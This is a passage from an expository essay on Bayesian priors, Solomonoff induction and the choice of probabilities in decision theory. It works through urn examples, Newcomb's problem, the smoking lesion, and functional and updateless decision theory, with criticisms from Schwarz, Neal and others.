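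In the mammogram example, the prior was a single number. Yudkowsky argues in *Priors as Mathematical Objects* that such a number is only a small part of what a person brings to the evidence. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, each red or white, and someone draws them one at a time without putting them back. Three people have different information about the urn:

- Anna knows that it holds five red balls and five white ones.
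- Ben knows that someone picked a number at random between 0 and 1, then made each ball red with that probability.
- Clara knows that someone tossed a fair coin for each ball and put in a red one for heads.

Before the first draw, all three give red a probability of 1/2. If the first ball is red, Anna knows that four of the remaining nine are red, so her probability for the next ball falls to 4/9. Ben now suspects that red balls are common, and his rises to 2/3. Clara has learned nothing about the other balls and stays at 1/2. If the draws go on producing red, their probabilities for the next ball are as follows:

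| Red balls drawn, with no white | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 6/7 | 1/2 |

Ben's figures come from Laplace's rule of succession. After R red and W white balls, the probability that the next is red is

(R + 1) / (R + W + 2)

In *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, Yudkowsky (2016) explains the rule with a billiard table. Someone rolls a ball, marks where it stops, then rolls more balls and counts how many stop on each side of the mark. The mark's position represents Ben's unknown proportion. If R balls have stopped on the left and W on the right, they and the mark make R + W + 1 points, with R + W + 2 gaps between and around them. The next ball is equally likely to land in any gap, and R + 1 of the gaps are left of the mark, so the chance that it lands on the left is (R + 1)/(R + W + 2). By the same rule,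 a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads 4 times in 30 tosses has a 5/32 chance of landing heads on the next.

Since Anna, Ben and Clara all start at 1/2, Yudkowsky denies that this number is their prior. The prior is the probability that each of them gives to every possible sequence of ten draws, a table with 1,024 entries. For five draws that go red, white, white, red, red, Ben's probability is

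1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60

Anna's probability is 5/126 and Clara's is 1/32. The table determines every later response to evidence. For example, the probability that the third ball is red after two whites is the sum of the entries that begin white, white, red divided by the sum of the entries that begin white, white. One reader replied that statisticians would usually call the whole table a model. Someone who thinks the three stories about the urn are equally likely can average the three tables. After three red balls, the averaged table gives a 62% chance that the next ball is red.

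All three people have coherent credences and update by Bayes' theorem, yet one expects the past to continue, one expects it to reverse, and one ignores it. Schwarz reports that Richard Jeffrey and Brian Skyrms seem to think that Laplace and de Finetti solved the problem of induction, that is, explained why past patterns should be any guide to the future, using only the rules of probability. Schwarz doubts this, and Clara's case supports his doubt. To learn from experience, a person must find some sequences more probable than others before seeing any of them. Yudkowsky adds in *Inductive Bias* that favoring some sequences speeds up learning only if those sequences are the ones that occur. If Anna were mistaken and the urn held ten red balls, each of the first five draws would make her predictions worse.

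### Symmetry and maximum entropy

The oldest proposal for choosing a prior is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works well for dice, but its answer depends on how a person lists the alternatives. Schwarz illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all lengths are equally likely, the next cube has a 1/2 chance of having a side under 1 cm. If instead all volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely, the chance is 1/8, because a cube with a side under 1 cm has a volume under 1 cubic centimetre.

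Jaynes extended the principle to cases where a person knows something, but not enough to fix the probabilities. The entropy of a distribution is

−Σ p × log(p)

where the sum runs over the alternatives. It is zero when one alternative is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Jaynes's rule is to consider every distribution that fits the known facts and choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would claim information that the person doesn't have. Suppose all you know about a die is that its average roll is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. The rule makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face one lower, so the probabilities rise from 5% for a one to 35% for a six.

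Maximum entropy still requires a list of alternatives. If you know nothing about the urn and treat its 1,024 possible sequences as the alternatives, each gets a probability of 1/1,024. This is Clara's prior, under which the balls already drawn never change your prediction for the next one. If you instead treat the number of red balls as the unknown, each number from 0 to 10 gets a probability of 1/11, as in Ben's prior, and you learn from the draws by Laplace's rule.

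Jaynes hoped to settle such choices by looking for changes that leave a problem the same. If we know nothing about an object's scale, switching from centimetres to inches should make no difference, so every doubling of size should have the same probability. For cubes with sides between 0.5 and 2 cm, this gives a 1/2 chance of a side under 1 cm, whether we work with lengths or volumes. But the factory in the puzzle has no smallest cube, so there are infinitely many doublings, and they can't all have the same positive probability.

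Indifference also makes it too hard to believe a general law. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* objects that the principle looks neutral but denies any such law is true, without evidence. The philosopher C. D. Broad studied the problem in 1918 for an urn with a finite number of balls, as Zabell (1989) recounts. For example, suppose there are a million ravens, every possible number of black ones is equally likely at first, and the first thousand seen are all black. The next raven is then almost certain to be black, but the probability that all million are black is only 1,001/1,000,001, about 0.1%.

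Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys answered that a general law should have a prior probability of its own. If "all ravens are black" starts at 10% and the other 90% is spread as before, observing a thousand ravens, all black, raises its probability to about 99%. They proposed giving simpler laws higher prior probabilities.

The philosopher John Norton rejects the search for a default prior. He argues that people may use probabilities only where background facts support them, and that a precise figure without such facts is a product of the method. Ben's prior meets this condition because someone picked a number at random, but nobody picked the proportion of black ravens that way.

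### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives a share to every pattern a computer could produce. It treats all data as a string of 0s and 1s. It also uses a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer if its input begins with suitable instructions. Suppose someone feeds this computer an endless series of fair coin tosses, written as bits. As *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* defines it, the prior probability of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. The tosses have a chance of 2^(−n) of spelling out any particular program of n bits, so

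M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over every program p that makes the output begin with x, leaving out programs that merely add bits to one already counted. A program of 10 bits therefore has 1,024 times the weight of a program of 20 bits. To predict the next bit, divide M of the string extended by that bit by M of the string so far.

This prior has a remarkable property, called dominance. For any rival method of assigning probabilities that a computer could carry out, there is a fixed fraction such that M gives every string at least that fraction of the rival's probability. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof, which goes as follows:

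1. Let Q be the rival. Some machine turns fair coin tosses into output that begins with x with probability Q(x), for every string x.
2. The universal computer imitates this machine whenever its input begins with a certain set of instructions. Let their length be k bits.
3. Random input begins with those instructions with probability 2^(−k).
4. If it does, the rest of the input still consists of fair coin tosses, so the output begins with x with probability Q(x).
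5. Other inputs can only add to the total, so M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) × Q(x).

M's total logarithmic score therefore never falls more than k bits behind Q's. Any weighted average of hypotheses has a fixed limit of this kind.

This limits how many mistakes M can make. Suppose the data follow a definite rule, so that Q gives the actual sequence a probability of 1. Then M always gives the data a probability of at least 2^(−k). Each time a bit occurs that M gave a probability of one half or less, M's probability for the data falls by at least half, which can happen at most k times. So if the instructions take 1,000 bits, M will make at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even in an endless sequence.

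If the data are partly random, even someone who knows the true probabilities will keep making wrong guesses, so the bound limits the gap between M's probability for the next bit and the true probability. Over the whole infinite sequence, the expected squares of these gaps add up to at most k × ln(2)/2, or about 0.35k. Because this total is finite, the expected squared gaps must shrink towards zero.

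### The price of universality

The number k depends on the universal computer's programming language, and Young notes that a poor choice of language can make the bounds arbitrarily large. In such a language, the program for "the sun rises every day until tomorrow and then stops" could be much shorter than the program for "the sun rises every day".

The usual reply, found in *Realism about the external world* (2026), is that any two universal computers can simulate each other, so their priors differ by at most constant factors, and the theory relies only on results that hold for all universal computers. But the constants can be huge. If translating one language into another takes 1,000 bits, the two priors may differ by a factor of 2^1000 on the data at hand. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that for any particular string, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference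 as large as one likes. This is the same problem that indifference had earlier. Solomonoff's prior treats all input bits as equally likely, but someone has to choose the language that determines what they mean, much as someone had to choose between lengths and volumes for the cubes.

Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever print another bit. A different definition would not avoid the problem, because an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that any predictor able to learn every computable pattern must be uncomputable. Given any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down whichever next bit it gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never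 gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern.

Admirers of Solomonoff's prior treat it as an ideal to approximate, for instance by running only short programs for a limited time. Sterkenburg replies that every approximation anyone can run loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. Any computable method also counts as an approximation under some choice of language and time limit, so the advice to approximate the ideal doesn't rule out any computable method. More modest versions can still be useful. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* offers a prior for repeated events that assigns separate shares of probability to "always or never", to simple fractions and to Laplace's even spread. This is similar to what Wrinch and Jeffreys did for ravens.

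The proof of dominance doesn't assume that the world favours short programs. Sterkenburg observes that the guarantee comes from giving every computable rival some positive weight, and that any other set of positive weights would give a similar guarantee. A partial defence of favouring short programs is that probabilities can't add up to more than 1. At most a million hypotheses can have a probability of a millionth or more, so nearly all long programs must get tiny weights under any prior. But a prior can still give a particular long program more weight than many short ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that "simplicity" is too vague a word to guide decisions. Solomonoff gave it an exact meaning, but only relative to a programming language. His theorem guarantees fast learning in a world that is simple by that standard, but gives no reason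 to think that ours is.

### How far shared data can bring people together

A common Bayesian answer to all these difficulties is that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose one person starts with Laplace's even spread over the possible biases of a coin, and another strongly expects the coin to be roughly fair, as if they had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. After 4 heads in 30 tosses, the first gives heads a 16% chance on the next toss and the second gives it 42%. After 400 heads in 3,000 tosses, their estimates are 13% and 15%.

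David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people see the same endless series of data, both conditionalize on it, and agree about which events have a probability of zero. Each is then certain that their probabilities for everything still to come will become arbitrarily close. Agreeing on which events have zero probability is a weaker condition than having a common prior, because their other probabilities may start far apart.

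The condition about zeros is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose Ben and Clara have an endless supply of balls instead of ten. Clara is certain that half of them will be red in the long run. Ben gives exactly one half a probability of zero, because it is a single point among infinitely many possible proportions. If 80% of the balls turn out red, Ben's probability that the next ball is red approaches 0.8, while Clara's stays at 0.5. Even when two people do come to agree, they may converge on the same error if both left the true explanation off their lists.

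Solomonoff priors for different languages do meet the condition, since each dominates the other. Sterkenburg reports Sven Neth's dilemma for anyone who relies on this. Defenders of the prior appeal to approximations when told that it can't be computed, and to convergence when told that it depends on a language. But two computable approximations need not converge with each other, so the defenders can't give both answers at once.

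The theorem also doesn't guarantee that two people will be close to agreement after any finite amount of evidence. However much they have seen, some pair of priors that meet the condition would still leave them far apart. A voter who wanted to know who had won in 2008 had to judge from finite evidence.

### A coherent delusion

*Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate his ideas. Most people would call him deluded, even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms and no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against him.

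His credence of 1 breaks Cromwell's rule against credences of 0 and 1, but following the rule might not cure his delusion. Suppose he starts with odds of a million to one in his own favour, and thinks that an ordinary economist is 20 times as likely to fail an exam as a great one. Five independent failures would bring him down to odds of about 1:3. But if he thinks that examiners fail great economists just as often as ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of failures would change his mind. His delusion then lies in his opinions about examiners, which are as much a part of his prior as his opinion of himself, just as Clara's belief in separate coin tosses was part of hers.

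Gilboa and his co-authors think that economists came to judge beliefs only by their coherence because they treated beliefs like tastes. They argue that reasoning can't settle whether someone should like the smell of tobacco, but it does rule out the belief that smoking is harmless. Many subjective Bayesians would reply that their theory was only meant to work out what follows from a prior. This position is consistent, but it leaves them unable to call the student irrational. Anyone who wants to do that needs a further standard, such as simplicity or a good record of prediction, and has to defend it on other grounds.

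Gilboa and colleagues also argue that a person may have too little information to choose any prior. A prior that covers every possible observation must describe what the person believed before observing anything, so no observation can help them choose it. The three economists accept priors for limited questions, especially when similar problems have come up before. Examples include the mammogram patient's 1% and the comparison classes that helped forecasters in the Good Judgment Project.

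## Which probabilities a decision should use

Even people who agree on a prior can disagree about how to maximize expected utility. In the biopsy example, the patient's credence in cancer was 7.8% whether or not she had the biopsy, so the same figure served for both acts. In other cases the act and the outcome are connected, and the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and U(o) is the value of each. The formula is incomplete until someone says what "if" means.

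*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of a woman who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Anyone who learned that she had taken the $1 would suspect a good reason, such as a man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she simply took the $1 instead of the $100, she would have $99 less. The probability that she is rich, given that she takes the $1, is a poor guide to what would happen if she took it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) concludes that a full account of good decisions needs a theory of what would happen under each act, and that no satisfactory one exists yet.

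### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before you choose, a predictor with a good record forecasts what you will do. It puts the million in the opaque box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to take both. Nothing can change the contents after that.

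| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In evidential decision theory, "the probability of o if a" is the ordinary conditional probability P(o|a). Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice a person makes, and that utility is proportional to money. The expected utilities are then

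one box: R × 1,000,000

both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher evidential expected value when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy, R, must be above 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. Nozick thought that people would disagree only about a nearly infallible predictor, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if it were right 60% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, expects that many people would still take one. At 60% accuracy, the evidential expected value is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both.

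In causal decision theory, only the effects of the act count. Let p be your credence that the opaque box is full. Your choice can't affect the contents, so p is the same for both acts:

one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes gains $1,000 whatever p is and however accurate the predictor is. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a version in which the opaque box has no back, so a friend behind it can see inside. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she knows you would get $1,000 more by taking both.

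The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each cause to its effect, show exactly how what a choice is evidence for differs from what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, a person's disposition causes both the prediction and the choice. Conditioning on the choice changes the credences about the disposition, and therefore about the prediction and the box's contents. To find out what the choice causes, Pearl removes the arrow leading into it, sets the choice, and recalculates only the probabilities of its effects. The box's contents aren't an effect of the choice, so their probability stays the same.

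An evidential agent must also condition on everything else it knows. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. Before choosing, she can therefore infer that the opaque box is almost certainly empty, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Evidential decision theory then also favours taking both. The 50.05% threshold applies only if the predictor's accuracy is still R given everything the chooser knows.

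### Trouble for both theories

Conditioning on the act looks worse in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. A simple evidential agent therefore refrains. But refraining can't remove the lesion, so the agent gives up a pleasure just to receive good news about its health. The philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news".

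Yudkowsky prefers a version about chewing gum, because smoking really does cause cancer. In it, gum protects against deadly throat abscesses, but a gene makes people both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of gum-chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. If 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene (these shares are invented), about 81% of chewers die, compared with 20% of non-chewers. Conditioning on the act alone therefore makes gum look deadly, although chewing it lowers the death rate both for people with the gene and for people without it.

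Evidentialists reply with the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. The lesion leads to smoking through a desire, which people can notice before they choose. Suppose 90% of those who feel the desire have the lesion. Someone who feels it has an 89% chance of cancer, and if the lesion affects the choice only through the desire, that figure is the same whether she smokes or not, so she may as well smoke. This is ordinary Bayesian conditioning on all the evidence. But the defence's supporters believe that the same self-knowledge leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to take only one.

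Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this reply. They add that nobody would smoke in a population of evidential agents, so there would be no correlation, and they advise philosophers to abandon the example. Neal would rather keep it and change the lesion so that it affects how people decide instead of what they want. Noticing a desire would then not help. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, doubts that such a case is possible.

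In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares consider stronger, you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and can foresee how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house is sound and you will pay, or if it has termites and you won't. Once you have the letter, then, you lose $1,000 if you pay, because the house is sound, and $1,000,000 if you refuse, because it has termites. An evidential agent therefore pays, however well it knows its own desires. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites. If the probability of termites is t, people who would refuse lose $1,000,000 × t on average, and people who would pay lose a further $1,000 × (1 − t). The predictor never writes to payers who have termites, which is the only reason that, as an evidentialist can point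 out, everyone who receives the letter and pays has a sound house.

Causal decision theory has its own difficulties with predictors. In a story made famous by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in whichever city Death has predicted he will be. He can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. If he expects to stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safe, but once he plans to flee, Damascus looks safe instead. One proposal is to settle on the credence at which both cities look equally good, 50.05% for staying.

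Now someone offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict the coin, so choosing by it would give him a 50% chance of survival, and he knows that otherwise he is certain to die. But he treats Death's location as causally independent of his choice, so by his calculation he already has about a 50% chance in either city, and he turns down the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational", though many causal decision theorists deny that their theory gets such cases wrong.

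### Timeless and functional decision theory

Nozick asked people who take one box to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the lesion. Yudkowsky starts his answer by pointing out that, before the predictor examined it, a causal agent would gladly bind itself to take one box, because that would cause the predictor to put in the million. It would see no point in binding itself to give up gum, since that wouldn't change its genes.

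Yudkowsky's short summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, explains the difference with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, about to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose you know exactly how each was built and set up but haven't worked out the answer. In an ordinary causal diagram, this knowledge would make the two displays independent. Yet if you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you expect the same number on Venus. Yudkowsky therefore adds the result of the multiplication to the diagram, with an arrow to each display.

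He treats decisions in the same way. An agent's reasoning is a computation, and a good predictor forecasts the agent's choice by working out the output of that computation. In timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as though it controlled this output wherever the computation takes place, including inside the predictor.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed this idea into functional decision theory, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented to academic philosophers. The theory also generalizes the programmer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance. This gives the agent an answer to puzzles like counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for money after the agent has lost a coin toss. An agent using functional decision theory reads "if a" as "if my decision function output a". It uses Pearl's method, but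 sets the function's output instead of the physical act.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the agent compares two possibilities:

- If the function's output is "one box", the agent takes one box and the predictor has probably put in the million. The expected utility is $990,000.
- If the output is "both boxes", the agent takes both and the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty. The expected utility is $11,000.

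The agent takes one box because it believes that the prediction and its choice depend on the same function. It doesn't believe that its choice sends a signal into the past. A lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. The agent therefore smokes, since its probability of cancer is the same either way. Gibbard and Harper had argued that nobody could consistently both take one box and smoke. A functional agent also refuses to pay the letter-writer, stays in Damascus to save $1,000, and cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

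### What functional decision theory leaves undefined

Functional decision theory keeps credences and expected utility, and an agent that follows it can believe the same things about the world as an evidential or causal agent. The usual Bayesian method is to condition on an observation and then pick the best act. An agent using functional decision theory instead asks which output its function should have for that observation, and it allows that a different output might have led it to see something else.

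The theory lacks an accepted definition of the probability an outcome would have if the function's output were different. A function that gives "one box" for a certain input does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336, so supposing that it gave "both boxes" means supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a diagram showing what depends on the function's output. Causal decision theorists need a diagram too, but Pearl has explained how to discover causes from observation and experiment. Nobody has explained how to discover what depends on a computation, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

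The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, thinks the problem is serious. He points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so supposing that the function had a different output implies both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. An agent that supposed this while staying certain of the axioms of arithmetic would also have incoherent credences. And it isn't clear whether a different output in one problem should change the outputs in others.

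Yudkowsky and Soares observe that mathematicians reason without trouble about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its denial must be impossible. The comparison is somewhat reassuring for an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own decision, but less so for one that has. Schwarz wonders why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

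Neal describes a realistic predictor for which the missing definition matters. It sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predicts from what others in each category have chosen, without modeling anyone's reasoning. Suppose it is right 60% of the time, so people who take one box average $600,000 and those who take both average $401,000. If its prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, a functional agent should take both boxes and will belong to the poorer group. If the prediction does depend on the function, the agent has to suppose that its output would change what strangers chose in the past, which Neal finds extravagant.

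At the other extreme, a predictor might simulate people in such detail that the simulation is conscious. A person facing the boxes couldn't tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so a causal agent takes one box too. Neal doubts that functional decision theory has an advantage in any case between these extremes. A friend who predicts your choice by thinking through your reasons might be such a case, but it is hard to say how much the friend's guess depends on the same function as your choice.

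### Do functional agents fare better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly by comparing how much utility each kind of agent would get on average if it faced the same problem many times.

| Agent | Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, without the tickle defence | Takes one box, averages $990,000 | Refrains and misses $1,000 |
| Causal | Takes both boxes, averages $11,000 | Smokes and gains $1,000 |
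| Functional | Takes one box, averages $990,000 | Smokes and gains $1,000 |

Causal decision theorists usually answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be rigged. A predictor could give a million dollars to anyone who always picks the alphabetically first option, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to decide. Newcomb's predictor, however, rewards everyone who takes one box, however they reach the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. They say they know of no fair problem in which an agent using functional decision theory does worse than its rivals, but admit they have no formal definition of fairness.

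Schwarz objects that the ranking depends on what you compare. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and you can see the million. A causal agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, while a functional agent takes one and leaves with $1,000,000. Or suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. A causal agent pays, while a functional agent refuses and is ruined, because it reasons that blackmailers seldom bother people who would refuse. Schwarz calls the refusal insane, since the agent can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

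Schwarz accepts that selfish functional agents often do better on average, because they are more likely to find a million in the box and less likely to meet a blackmailer. But he thinks it fairer to compare agents who face the same choice, however they came to face it. A reader replied that with a perfect predictor, a functional agent would never receive the demand. Schwarz answered that he meant a reliable but fallible predictor, who will sometimes blackmail the wrong person. An engineer deciding which kind of agent to build has good reason to count the blackmail that never happens, but it is harder to see why someone already holding the blackmail letter should count it.

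Schwarz also thinks the idea of a fair problem assumes what it is meant to prove. A causal decision theorist can say Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the chooser can't control. An evidentialist can take "depends" to mean correlation and claim that evidential agents do best. Functional decision theory does best if "depends" has the meaning its supporters give it.

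In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's answer were "no child", he would probably never have been born, so if he follows it too, he has the child and is miserable. If he followed causal decision theory instead, he would stay childless and be happier, even with the same father. He already exists when he makes his decision, and he owes his life to his father's decision. A defender of functional decision theory could therefore not justify his choice by saying that he owes his life to this way of choosing.

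Schwarz suggests a different way to get some of the benefits. An agent that follows causal decision theory, but is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, will refuse to pay blackmailers, who will then learn to leave it alone. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that many people in the community around LessWrong take the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. The older dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is also unresolved. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) blames part of the deadlock on authors who say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Sjölander proposes to measure a theory by what would happen if everyone in a population had to follow it, for instance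 through education or public policy. That would make the comparison precise, but Schwarz denies that average success across a population is the right test of a decision theory.

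## Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

Functional decision theory's idea of choosing a whole policy in advance comes from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. Updateless decision theory answers a puzzle in which even an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem can do badly on average.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an honest predictor, Omega, that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands the other way, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 when asked. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) restates the puzzle for an agent that starts with $100 and has to answer on heads. If Omega always predicts correctly, the agent ends up with these balances:

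| | Heads | Tails | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse if asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to pay. This holds even if Omega predicts poorly, as long as it is right more than 50.5% of the time about both payers and refusers.

Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the money. An agent that updates gives tails a probability of 0, so it compares having $0 if it pays with having $100 if it refuses, and it refuses. Causal and evidential decision theory both lead to this choice. The evidential agent has already seen the coin, so nothing it does could be evidence of a prize.

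Nesov specified that Omega never repeats the offer, so paying earns no reputation. You also first hear of the game after the toss, which is too late to sign a contract that would fine you $1,000 for refusing. Evidential and causal agents would both have liked to commit themselves earlier. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an evidential agent would agree to pay at any time before it saw the coin, provided it thought its decision was correlated with Omega's prediction. A causal agent would agree only before Omega had examined it, since a later promise couldn't affect the prediction. Either might still pay after seeing heads if it suspected it was a simulation Omega was running to make the prediction.

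One reader proposed a more ordinary version. Only two tickets are left in a lottery, and one wins $10,000. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a ticket for you, picks the losing one, and asks for his money back. Two other readers said they would pay him. But you might pay Bob out of friendship or in the hope of future favours, and those reasons don't apply to Omega. Bob might also have handed over the winnings even to a neighbour who would never have repaid him.

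### How updateless decision theory works

Dai starts with a program, S, that has to choose an output. Its input, X, contains all its memories and sensory data. If S returns Y on X, every program that runs S or a logical equivalent of it on X also gets Y. A predictor that works out what S would do is one of these programs. This is the same idea as in Yudkowsky's example of two calculators that must show the same product.

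Dai then treats the universe itself as a program with S running somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program describes its universe, so it has a list of candidates, each with a prior weight. To choose an output for X, it does the following:

1. For each possible output, it works out how every world-program on the list would run if S returned that output on X.
2. Where it can't complete the calculation, it assigns probabilities to the possible results. This is logical uncertainty, which Dai left as an open problem.
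3. It multiplies the value of each run by its probability and by the weight of its world-program, and adds up the results.
4. It returns the output with the highest total.

An agent that follows Bayes' theorem would also delete the worlds that X rules out and scale up the weights of the rest, but Dai's agent does neither. It can ignore a world-program only if its output for X makes no difference there.

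In the mugging, the heads program runs S on the input "heads" and takes $100 if the output is "give $100". In the tails program, S never receives "heads" as input, but a predictor computes what S would return if it did. S's output on "heads" therefore affects the result of both programs. The agent compares an average of $5,050 for paying with $100 for refusing, as it would have done before the toss, and pays.

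Dai's first version chose the best output for each input separately, which can go wrong when two outputs have to match. Suppose someone shows the agent a coin and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If the agent expects to choose $10 after tails, then $10 is also its best choice after heads. In 2010 Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses its whole policy at once, and it then takes $20 on both sides. If wᵢ is the weight of world i and Uᵢ(π) is the value of what happens there under policy π, the agent chooses the policy that maximizes

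Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(π)

### When it gives the same answers as Bayes' theorem

Most decisions don't involve a predictor, and for these the theory should agree with ordinary updating. Dai tests this on Anna's urn, which holds five red balls and five white ones. A program draws the balls one at a time. Before each draw, it runs S on the colours so far and takes the output as the probability of red. After the draw, it adds the logarithmic score to a running total. S looks for the rule with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls.

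Consider the prediction after one red ball. It affects the score only in runs that begin with red, which are half of all runs, and the second ball is red in 4/9 of those. If S predicts q, this part of the average score is

1/2 × [4/9 × log(q) + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

The logarithmic score is proper, so the expression in brackets is highest when q is 4/9, and the factor of 1/2 in front doesn't change that. S therefore predicts 4/9, just as Anna does. In Dai's sample run, the draws begin red, red, white, white, red, and the predicted probabilities of red before each draw are 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7 and 1/2. The total score for all ten balls is −7.98 bits. Any other run would score the same, because the colours can come out in 252 equally likely orders and the logarithm of 1/252 is −7.98.

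The 1/2 cancels for a general reason. If what the agent does after observing x affects only the worlds in which it observes x, the best act is the one that maximizes the weighted sum over those worlds. An agent that updates maximizes the same sum divided by P(x). Since P(x) is the same positive number for every act, dividing by it doesn't change which act is best.

In the biopsy decision, women with cancer and a positive mammogram have a prior weight of 0.008, and healthy women with a positive mammogram have about 0.095. With the earlier values, the policy of doing nothing after a positive result contributes 0.008 × −50, or −0.4, and having a biopsy contributes about −0.103. Dividing both by 0.103, the total weight of a positive result, gives the −3.9 and −1 that the patient got by updating.

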